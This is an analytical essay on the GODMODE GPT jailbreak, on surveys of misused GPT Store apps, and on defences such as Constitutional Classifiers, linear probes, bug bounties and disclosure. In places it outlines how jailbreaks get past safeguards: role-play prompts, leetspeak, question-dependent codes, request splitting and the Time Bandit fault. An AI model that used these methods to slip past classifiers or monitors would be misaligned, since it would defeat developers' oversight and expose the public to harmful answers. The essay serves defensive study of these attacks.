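A malicious GPT in the usual sense attacks its own users. *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) describes GPTs that pose as helpful chatbots while threatening their users' privacy and security. It advises users to be cautious and suggests that the community could help keep malicious builders out of the store, as it does with Android apps. These defences work because users want to avoid the harm, so someone whose holiday-planning GPT sends them to a phishing site has good reason to report it.

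GODMODE GPT was advertised as ignoring safety rules, and its users wanted that, so a warning would have given them no new information. Satisfied users also had little reason to report it, so a complaint was more likely to come from someone who saw the post on X and disapproved.

*GPTracker* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a large survey of misuse in the GPT Store, found a GPT that shows how widely a product can spread when people want to use it. It was advertised as rewriting machine-generated text so that AI detectors would miss it. People had used it about 300,000 times, which had made it easier to find, and it ranked 18th in the store's writing category. The survey's average for all 2,051 misused GPTs implies a total of about 740,000 conversations, so this one GPT had roughly two-fifths of them.

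A low rating may even mean that a GPT refused what users asked for. Among the misused GPTs, those for pornography and for privacy violations had the lowest average ratings, and Shen and colleagues suggested that stricter safeguards in those areas might be the reason.

User feedback can also fail when users want to avoid the harm. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, tested the accuracy of medical GPTs. Among the 1,000 most used, the correlations between accuracy and how often people used and reviewed them were all close to zero. Patients want correct answers but often can't recognise wrong ones. GODMODE GPT's users may have had the same difficulty judging its answers, in addition to having no motive to complain about its purpose.

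A builder could also use an unrestricted chatbot as bait, connecting it to an outside service that collects what people type. Users who came for forbidden answers might expect odd behaviour and be embarrassed to report it. The coverage of GODMODE GPT contains no sign of this.

GPTs that attack their users seem to be rare in the store, but they are hard to count. Shen and colleagues checked the web domains that appeared on GPTs and found 50 malicious domains on 446 GPTs, about 0.06 per cent of those they collected. Some posed as trading platforms. Su and colleagues found no malicious redirects among their 1,000 GPTs.

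Domain checks are an uncertain guide to malicious intent, though. Shen and colleagues used VirusTotal, which combines the results of many security scanners. When Hou and colleagues used it to check app authors' domains, it flagged 677 of 7,623 as malicious or suspicious, while Google Safe Browsing flagged none. The researchers' other tests found malicious intent in only 106 of the 4,264 apps from the flagged domains.

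### How many GPTs broke the rules

Estimates of how many GPTs break the rules vary widely. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) found violations in more than half of the GPTs it tested, whereas Shen and colleagues found misuse in about one in 370. These results are compatible because the researchers chose different GPTs and counted different things.

| Study | GPTs examined | What counted | Share |
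|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297, found by searching the store | Name, description or sample questions that show misuse | 0.27% |
| Su and colleagues | 1,000, chosen mainly for their features | A service that itself breaks OpenAI's policies | 0.8% |
| Hou and colleagues | 22,961 in the GPT Store with instructions the researchers could obtain | Instructions that two automated methods both flagged | 3.19% |
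| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782 in three policy-sensitive areas | At least one reply that breaks a policy | 58.7% |

Su and colleagues published their study in May 2024, the same month as both jailbreaks. They manually identified eight services that violated policy, none of which was a general jailbreak. Two were virtual girlfriends, two involved gambling, and the others had problems with copyright, academic fraud, political content and vulgarity.

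The study's sample favoured GPTs that could analyse data, run code or handle files, because those features mattered for its other security tests. A jailbreak GPT needs none of these features, so the sample may have missed GPTs like Pliny's, and the 0.8 per cent figure is not an estimate for the whole store.

Shen and colleagues studied far more GPTs but examined each one less closely. Every two weeks from 26 March to 23 October 2024, they searched the store for each of 10,000 common English words. A small version of GPT-4o then scored each GPT's name, description and sample questions against a list of forbidden uses. Two of the researchers checked the 3,166 GPTs that scored above a threshold and kept the 2,051 that both considered misused. The largest categories were illegal activity, fraud and economic harm (which included gambling).

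This figure is probably too low for the store. The researchers dropped GPTs on which they disagreed, and a builder could avoid a high score by writing an innocent description. In a test on GPTs with middling or high scores, the threshold caught 83 per cent of the misused ones. The test did not include GPTs with low scores, so it couldn't show how many of those were misused. The total also doesn't show how many GPTs had a jailbreak built in, because the forbidden uses were kinds of harm, such as fraud or malware, with no separate entry for jailbreaks.

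Hou and colleagues examined the instructions themselves, which should be better evidence of what a builder intended. They collected 786,036 apps from six stores but obtained instructions for only 57,317. For the GPT Store, they had to extract the instructions by chatting with the GPTs, and got them for about 3.5 per cent of those collected. They checked the instructions with a language model and a dictionary of 31,783 "toxic" words, and counted an app as malicious only if both flagged it.

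By this measure, 3.19 per cent of the GPTs had malicious intent, compared with 54.28 per cent of the apps on FlowGPT, a rival store. "Malicious" is a misleading word for many of these apps. Most of the flagged content was sexual, violent or profane, and the most common flagged words included "love", "fight" and "power", several of which could appear in an adventure story or a romantic role-play. FlowGPT also lets developers decide whether to publish their instructions, and those who publish may differ from those who don't.

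FlowGPT hosted at least one app with a purpose similar to GODMODE GPT's. Its public description was a friendly greeting, but its instructions told the model to accept dangerous requests, such as those for ransomware. Pliny advertised GODMODE GPT openly as a jailbreak, whereas visitors to this app couldn't tell from the description that it was meant to accept such requests.

Hou and colleagues also tested apps with plain requests for things such as malware and phishing emails, without a jailbreak in the question. They found 616 apps that could carry out at least one kind of malicious task. This comes closer to measuring finished products, but the researchers don't report putting the same questions to the underlying models, and some of those models might have helped without the app builder's instructions.

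Rodriguez and colleagues did make that comparison. They chose GPTs for romance, cybersecurity and academic work, and wrote test questions to suit each one, using direct questions rather than jailbreaks. A language model judged the replies, and its F1 score against human labels was 0.975 out of 1. F1 accounts for both missed violations and false alarms.

A GPT failed if even one reply broke a policy, so the share of bad replies could be much lower than 58.7 per cent. If each reply had a 10 per cent chance of breaking a policy, a GPT that answered ten independent questions would fail about 65 per cent of the time. Some of the policies also cover conduct that isn't dangerous in the way a drug recipe is. OpenAI's ban on GPTs for romantic companionship, for instance, was a decision about what it wanted on its platform.

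The researchers compared the custom GPTs with GPT-4 and GPT-4o and concluded that most violations came from the underlying model. Customisation tended to strengthen existing tendencies and seldom created new ones. A high failure rate among custom GPTs is therefore weak evidence that builders were trying to get past refusals. There is no known comparison of this kind for Futurism's test of GODMODE GPT.

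### GPTs as targets

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tested 14,904 GPTs drawn at random from a larger catalogue and reported that more than 95 per cent lacked adequate protection. The researchers acted as attacking users, sending each GPT hostile prompts and checking whether it would depart from its normal behaviour.

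If a visitor talks a library's chess tutor into writing a phishing email, the tutor is vulnerable, but its builder did nothing wrong and people who ask about chess are in no danger from it. GODMODE GPT, by contrast, was meant to answer forbidden questions, so its user had no need to attack it. The 95 per cent figure doesn't measure how many GPTs builders had designed that way. The 773 successful jailbreaks on 1,000 GPTs that Su and colleagues reported were also attacks by users.

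In these tests, role-play attacks worked on 96.51 per cent of the GPTs, which suggests that a user with a suitable text could often get some unwanted behaviour without a special GPT. For such users, GODMODE GPT would have been mainly a convenience. But success varied greatly with the method. The "Do-Everything-Now" prompt, which from its name seems closest to Pliny's general jailbreaks, had a success rate of only 19.27 per cent even in the categories of GPT most prone to it. People without a good prompt of their own had more to gain from a GPT that someone else had already jailbroken.

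### Whether GODMODE GPT was typical

GODMODE GPT probably relied on its builder's instructions alone, without any tools. About 80 per cent of the misused GPTs that Shen and colleagues tested worked this way, and nothing in the coverage suggests that Pliny's needed more.

Others advertised jailbreaks too. On 31 May 2024, two days after Pliny's announcement, another builder created a GPT called Vortex GPT, with the word "JAILBROKEN" in its title. It became unavailable in the second half of July, and on 3 August the same builder made a new Vortex GPT without that word. Pliny's GPT might have inspired the original, but the only evidence is the timing.

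Vortex GPT therefore lasted at least six weeks, compared with a few hours for GODMODE GPT. Many other misused GPTs also stayed up for a long time. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 of them to OpenAI on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 were gone two weeks later. OpenAI evidently agreed that many of them should be removed, yet they had remained in the store even though their public descriptions revealed the misuse. GODMODE GPT's removal looks unusually quick by comparison, most likely because of the publicity.

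The comparison is biased, however, because a survey every two weeks misses short-lived GPTs. The crawls before and after GODMODE GPT took place on 22 May and 5 June, so it would not have appeared in the data even if Pliny had listed it in the store. OpenAI may have removed many other jailbreak GPTs just as quickly without anyone outside the company noticing.

The attention GODMODE GPT received was much further from the norm. Among the GPTs that Shen and colleagues did not class as misused, 89 per cent had 100 conversations or fewer. Of the 6,233 medical GPTs that Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood collected in January 2026, 85.58 per cent had under 100 conversations, and only 15 had more than 100,000. However many people used GODMODE GPT, a moderately viral post promoted it and several news stories covered it within days, whereas most builders start with no audience.

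Publishing is also concentrated. One author had published 690 of the medical GPTs, and the 20 most prolific had published 26 per cent. A platform could therefore check about a quarter of that catalogue by reviewing 20 accounts. The same approach would do much less against jailbreaks like Pliny's, because 92 per cent of the builders of misused GPTs in Shen and colleagues' data had made only one, although one builder made 97 GPTs in four hours for evading AI detectors.

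GODMODE GPT was also meant to answer whatever the user asked, while most of the rule-breaking GPTs in these studies had a particular purpose, such as giving gambling advice or hiding the use of AI in an essay. Ordinary ChatGPT would probably have refused Futurism's request about LSD, and if so, GODMODE GPT answered because of Pliny's instructions. By contrast, the underlying model would have produced most of the violations that Rodriguez and colleagues found even without a builder's instructions.

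GODMODE used a common method but is best treated as an outlier in publicity and breadth. Its fame is a poor guide to how many similar GPTs existed, and the GPT Store surveys can't be used to count them either, because they missed GPTs shared only by link.

### Skills and plugins

The plugins replacing custom GPTs resemble agent skills. An AI agent is a program in which a model uses other software to carry out tasks, and a skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that a user adds to the agent. People can publish skills in online registries, much as they listed GPTs in the store.

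Some lessons from the GPT Store should carry over to these registries. Researchers will still need to distinguish between a package's description, its instructions to the model and the model's resulting behavior. They will also need to ask the model the same questions without the package. Filtering by name will probably achieve little, since a builder can drop the word "jailbroken" from a skill's title as easily as from a GPT's.

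Skills should be easier to inspect than GPTs. Hou and colleagues had to extract instructions from GPTs one at a time, but anyone who downloads a skill can usually read its files. A registry can check every package it holds, although reading the instructions may not reveal how a model will respond to them.

A jailbreak plugin shared as a ZIP file is likely to be harder to remove than GODMODE GPT, because OpenAI can refuse to list it in its directory but can't delete the copies people already have. Recipients get most of the convenience of GODMODE GPT, and the file can keep circulating, as the launch-day prompt could.

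Scripts also make the package more dangerous to whoever installs it. A custom GPT's instructions could mislead a user, but a script with enough access can change files or send data from the user's computer. People who download a jailbreak skill from a stranger may be willing to break the provider's rules but not realise that they have also given the stranger access to their computer.

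## Removing the copy and repairing the weakness

OpenAI took GODMODE GPT down, which stopped everyone from using that copy of Pliny's jailbreak but did not change how GPT-4o would respond to the same instructions elsewhere. To change that, OpenAI would have had to block the text, retrain the model, or add a classifier that could recognise the harmful questions or answers.

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves open |
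|---|---|---|
| Deleting a shared GPT | All use of that GPT | A new GPT with the same instructions, or the same text pasted into a chat |
| Blocking a known prompt | Copies of the text, and perhaps close variants | Reworded versions |
| Retraining the model | Requests that resemble the new training examples, even in different words | Jailbreaks unlike those examples |
| Adding a classifier | Questions or answers it recognises as harmful, even if the model doesn't refuse | Subjects it doesn't cover and disguises it can't read |

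Suppose a reader has set up a version of the library's chatbot that names the murderers in novels. The library can delete it in a minute, but the reader can make another tomorrow. A rule that rejects the reader's exact instructions works until somebody changes a few words. Retraining the chatbot takes longer, and the retrained chatbot might refuse to say whether a novel has a happy ending. A separate program that checks replies for murderers' names could catch a leak regardless of how the reader got it, but only for novels included in its data.

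OpenAI now uses all of these together. Its system card for GPT-5.6, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-5.6*, states that "no single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse" and lists training, checks while the model writes, signals from users' accounts, and enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), such safeguards are layered so that if one fails, another may prevent the harm or alert staff.

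### What the removal achieved

The removal mattered most to people who couldn't write or find a jailbreak themselves. A post on X usually gets most of its attention in the first day or two, so the link probably reached far fewer people because it stopped working within hours.

But Pliny still had his instructions and could paste them into an ordinary chat or a new GPT. The removal also did not deter the builder of Vortex GPT two days later.

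OpenAI had a copy of the instructions too. It could have searched for other GPTs that contained them, or used them as examples when it next trained a model to refuse. It may have done both, but it told Futurism only that it had taken action over a policy violation. There is good evidence that OpenAI removed the GPT, but none that it repaired the weakness the GPT exploited.

### Whether OpenAI patched the launch-day prompt

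VentureBeat did not say how OpenAI had patched the launch-day prompt or how the outlet knew about the patch. Pliny said in the same article that nobody had fully patched any of his jailbreaks.

Both accounts could be right. If OpenAI had blocked the exact text, the prompt would have stopped working for people who pasted it in, but Pliny could have changed two words and kept using it. A partial repair could also have produced both accounts. If a patch had cut the prompt's success rate from 80 per cent to 20 per cent per attempt, most people who tried it once would have concluded that OpenAI had fixed it, but someone who made five independent attempts would have had a 67 per cent chance of at least one success.

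To settle the question, somebody would have had to test the prompt many times on a fixed set of requests, before and after the supposed patch, along with slightly reworded versions of the prompt and the plain requests as a control. If only the original wording had stopped working, OpenAI had probably blocked that text. If the reworded versions had also become much less effective, it had more likely retrained the model or added a classifier. Running the same test through the API, which may not have had ChatGPT's filters, could have helped to distinguish retraining from a classifier.

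Neither VentureBeat nor Pliny presented such a test, and the coverage of the two jailbreaks includes no independent test. Pliny gave a little more detail, saying he retested prompts after people complained, but he was judging his own work and gave no counts. The two accounts are most consistent with a partial patch.

OpenAI has since published before-and-after results for a different weakness. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes attempts to extract the private reasoning a model writes before it answers, which a rival could use to train its own model. An automated attacker that adapted its methods succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. These figures are much better evidence of a repair than the word "patched", although OpenAI ran the test itself, and because both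 the model and the safeguards changed, the figures don't show which made the difference.

### Defences against obfuscated text

Before a filter checks a message, a program can normalise it by changing digits back into letters, decoding Base64 and replacing look-alike characters. Where a digit could stand for two letters, the program can check both readings. This works well for widely used disguises, but a program with a list of common swaps can't undo a code that two parties have just made up.

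A language model can act as a more flexible normaliser. When grading jailbreaks for an experiment in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one to turn disguised answers into plain English before scoring them. Doing the same for every message in a live chatbot would add cost and delay.

Developers can instead train the filter to classify altered text directly. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic made new versions of example questions and answers by translating them, paraphrasing them, applying known jailbreaks and combining these methods. Each version kept its original label, so the classifier learned that a harmful question remains harmful in another form. Using more kinds of alteration generally made the classifiers better at catching jailbreaks. The same kind of training is the remedy for mismatched generalisation in the model itself, but a developer can apply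 it to a classifier without retraining the model.

Some disguised answers make sense only to someone who has seen the question. Suppose a reader asks the library's chatbot to give each suspect in a novel the name of a cake and then say who did it. The chatbot replies, "It was the lemon sponge." A filter that reads only replies would miss this, even if it could decode altered spellings. A classifier that reads the question and answer together can detect that the chatbot has named the murderer.

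This last defence is unnecessary against leetspeak, because a reader can understand "th3 butl3r" without seeing the question. A classifier trained on altered text should therefore catch most leetspeak answers like those in Pliny's screenshots, provided it covers their subject.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions on a dangerous subject. The researchers were concerned with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a beginner would need reliable help with many steps.

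The "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues had a model without refusal training write questions and answers for each category, added the altered versions, and trained two classifiers on the results. They also trained the input classifier, which reads the user's message, to block attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable without the question. The output classifier rescores the reply after every token and stops it once the score passes a threshold.

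To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults, through the company HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They were given ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

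Participants tried encoding and other disguises, but the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others earned points by producing very long answers. Sharma and colleagues noted that Pliny's "God-Mode" jailbreak, which works on models without classifiers, was not among the successful attacks. They cited a 2025 version, which may differ from the text inside GODMODE GPT.

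The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44 per cent of conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals there by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. It blocked more than 95 per cent of a set of test jailbreaks, while the model's own refusals alone blocked 14 per cent. The set included kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data, but the test was automated, so nobody was adapting their attacks to the new version.

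Safety training reduced harmful answers much less than classifiers did. On a sample of prompts from the bounty, a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer about 16 per cent of the time, and safety training cut this to about 14 per cent. An input classifier reduced it to 2 per cent, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The starting rate was low because many participants had changed their questions so much that even an unrestricted model gave little harmful detail.

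A classifier that detects a harmful exchange also has to stop it. During the bounty, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. ChatGPT had a similar fault, according to CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security faults, tested a jailbreak called Time Bandit on GPT-4o. Several times in a row, ChatGPT removed the tester's message for breaking its usage policies and then answered it anyway.

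### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Some testers split a request into pieces, scattered them through harmless material and had the model reassemble them. Others got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so that it could be understood only alongside the question.

These methods made the model's answers worse. Two jailbreaks that combined scattering with disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent and 32.3 per cent. These relative losses, called jailbreak taxes, were 34 and 56 per cent. The researchers were more worried by the gap between the two, because it suggested that somebody could find a disguise that reduced accuracy less.

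They replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply, as the model writes it, in the context of the question. This was harder to bypass but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they then used a small classifier to screen all traffic and pass about a tenth of it to a larger one.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes while writing, so it adds almost no computation. Those numbers also reflect how the guarded model interprets the text, which may help the probe detect disguised text that a smaller classifier can't decode.

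Training a probe to judge an unfinished reply is difficult because each training conversation has a single label but may turn harmful only near the end. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave most weight to the places where the scores for harm were highest. Training then didn't penalize the probe for scoring a harmless opening as harmless, and the averaging made one odd token less likely to trigger it.

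When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5 per cent of traffic, a classifier built from the model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination caught more jailbreaks than either part alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

Anthropic paid people to try to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that drew answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Compute use is relative to Anthropic's rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

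| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are clearer than the gain in security. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the last would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025. But their rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, so most of the drop did not come from the new architecture.

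No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Participants had also found none for the earlier system with a small and a larger classifier, but experts working outside the bounty later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that produces no universal jailbreak is therefore limited evidence that a determined expert would fail to find one.

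These classifiers would not have stopped everything GODMODE GPT did. They cover weapons capable of mass harm, which excludes Futurism's question about hot-wiring a car. A developer could write a constitution for car theft or fraud, but with each added subject, the classifier might block more harmless questions by mistake.

### OpenAI's current jailbreak tests

A repaired weakness may not stay repaired. Zvi noted a loss of jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, less than three months after it released GPT-6 Astra.

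OpenAI used two kinds of jailbreak test on GPT-6 Astra. Static tests use fixed prompts, like the launch-day prompt that people pasted into ChatGPT. Multi-turn tests spread an attack over several messages, as Time Bandit did. OpenAI concluded from its own offline tests, and from jailbreak testing by staff and outsiders, that Astra was significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer exchanges.

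Such results are easier to compare between models released close together than across years, because OpenAI changes the tests. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI applied jailbreaks to requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark after removing the examples that all its models, including GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. The remaining requests were harder, so the scores can't be compared with those from the full benchmark.

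On that set, GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than its predecessor, while GPT-5.2 Instant did worse. OpenAI attributed some of the Instant version's errors to the automated grader, and the rest appeared to be a real decline on requests about illicit activities. GPT-5.5 also did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking in its jailbreak tests, according to Zvi's *GPT 5.5*.

New training methods have not ended the problem. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe completions instead of flat refusals, but several groups of researchers reportedly jailbroke it anyway, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*. Its StrongREJECT results were comparable to those of the earlier models GPT-4o and o3. Retraining can make particular attacks less effective, but resistance does not reliably rise with each release, so OpenAI has to test every new model for old weaknesses.

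### Whether to publish a jailbreak

Pliny released both of his jailbreaks to the public immediately and considered this a public service. Immediate publication lets outsiders check a claim, as Futurism's reporters did with GODMODE GPT, and the publicity can prompt the company to act.

The objection to publication is that people who want harmful answers get the jailbreak as soon as the company does. A software maker can often fix a fault with an update, after which the published details do much less damage to anyone who has installed it. Nobody has shown that a developer can fix jailbreaks in the same way, so a published one may keep working, with small changes, for a long time. Supporters of publication can reply that if a full repair never comes, waiting for one means never telling the public. That is a good argument for setting a deadline, but a weak one for giving the company no notice.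 It also doesn't justify releasing a ready-made chatbot that exploited the weakness, since Pliny could have told people about the weakness without it.

Disclosure of the Time Bandit jailbreak was slower. A researcher, Dave Kuszmar, reported it, and CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024, reproduced the fault and published a note 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. This gave OpenAI time to respond before the publicity, and the public got confirmation from an organisation that had not invented the jailbreak.

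The note was less useful as evidence of a repair. CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the vulnerability, but did not explain how or report a second test. In the statement CERT/CC quoted, OpenAI thanked the researcher and described its constant work on safety, but did not claim to have fixed this fault. The note listed the company's status as "Unknown". "Mitigated" was no easier to check than VentureBeat's "patched". Private notice doesn't guarantee a repair either. Wei and colleagues had warned OpenAI about a range of jailbreaks before publishing in 2023, and Pliny still needed only about four hours to jailbreak GPT-4o.

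A bug bounty keeps working jailbreaks out of circulation and pays for long, difficult testing that few people would do unpaid. It also gives the developer a record of failed attempts, which can be as useful for training as the successes. But these bounties cover only a narrow set of jailbreaks. Anthropic's bounty paid for universal jailbreaks on weapons, so answers about LSD and hot-wiring would have earned nothing. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 was also for universal jailbreaks, and researchers could take part only if they were invited or their application was accepted.

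The developer also chooses the questions, the participants and how much to publish. Sharma and colleagues described their overall method but withheld some details for security. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to trust part of the account. Payment can also distort the search, as it did when participants found it easier to exploit the grading than to defeat the classifiers.

A disclosure process close to the one used for Time Bandit would probably have been best for a jailbreak like GODMODE GPT, which worked on everyday harms that a typical bounty doesn't cover. An independent body could have privately run the kind of test Futurism ran publicly, then published its findings after a fixed period whether or not OpenAI had acted. It would also have needed to repeat the test after any repair and publish the success rates from before and after, which CERT/CC's note on Time Bandit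 did not include.
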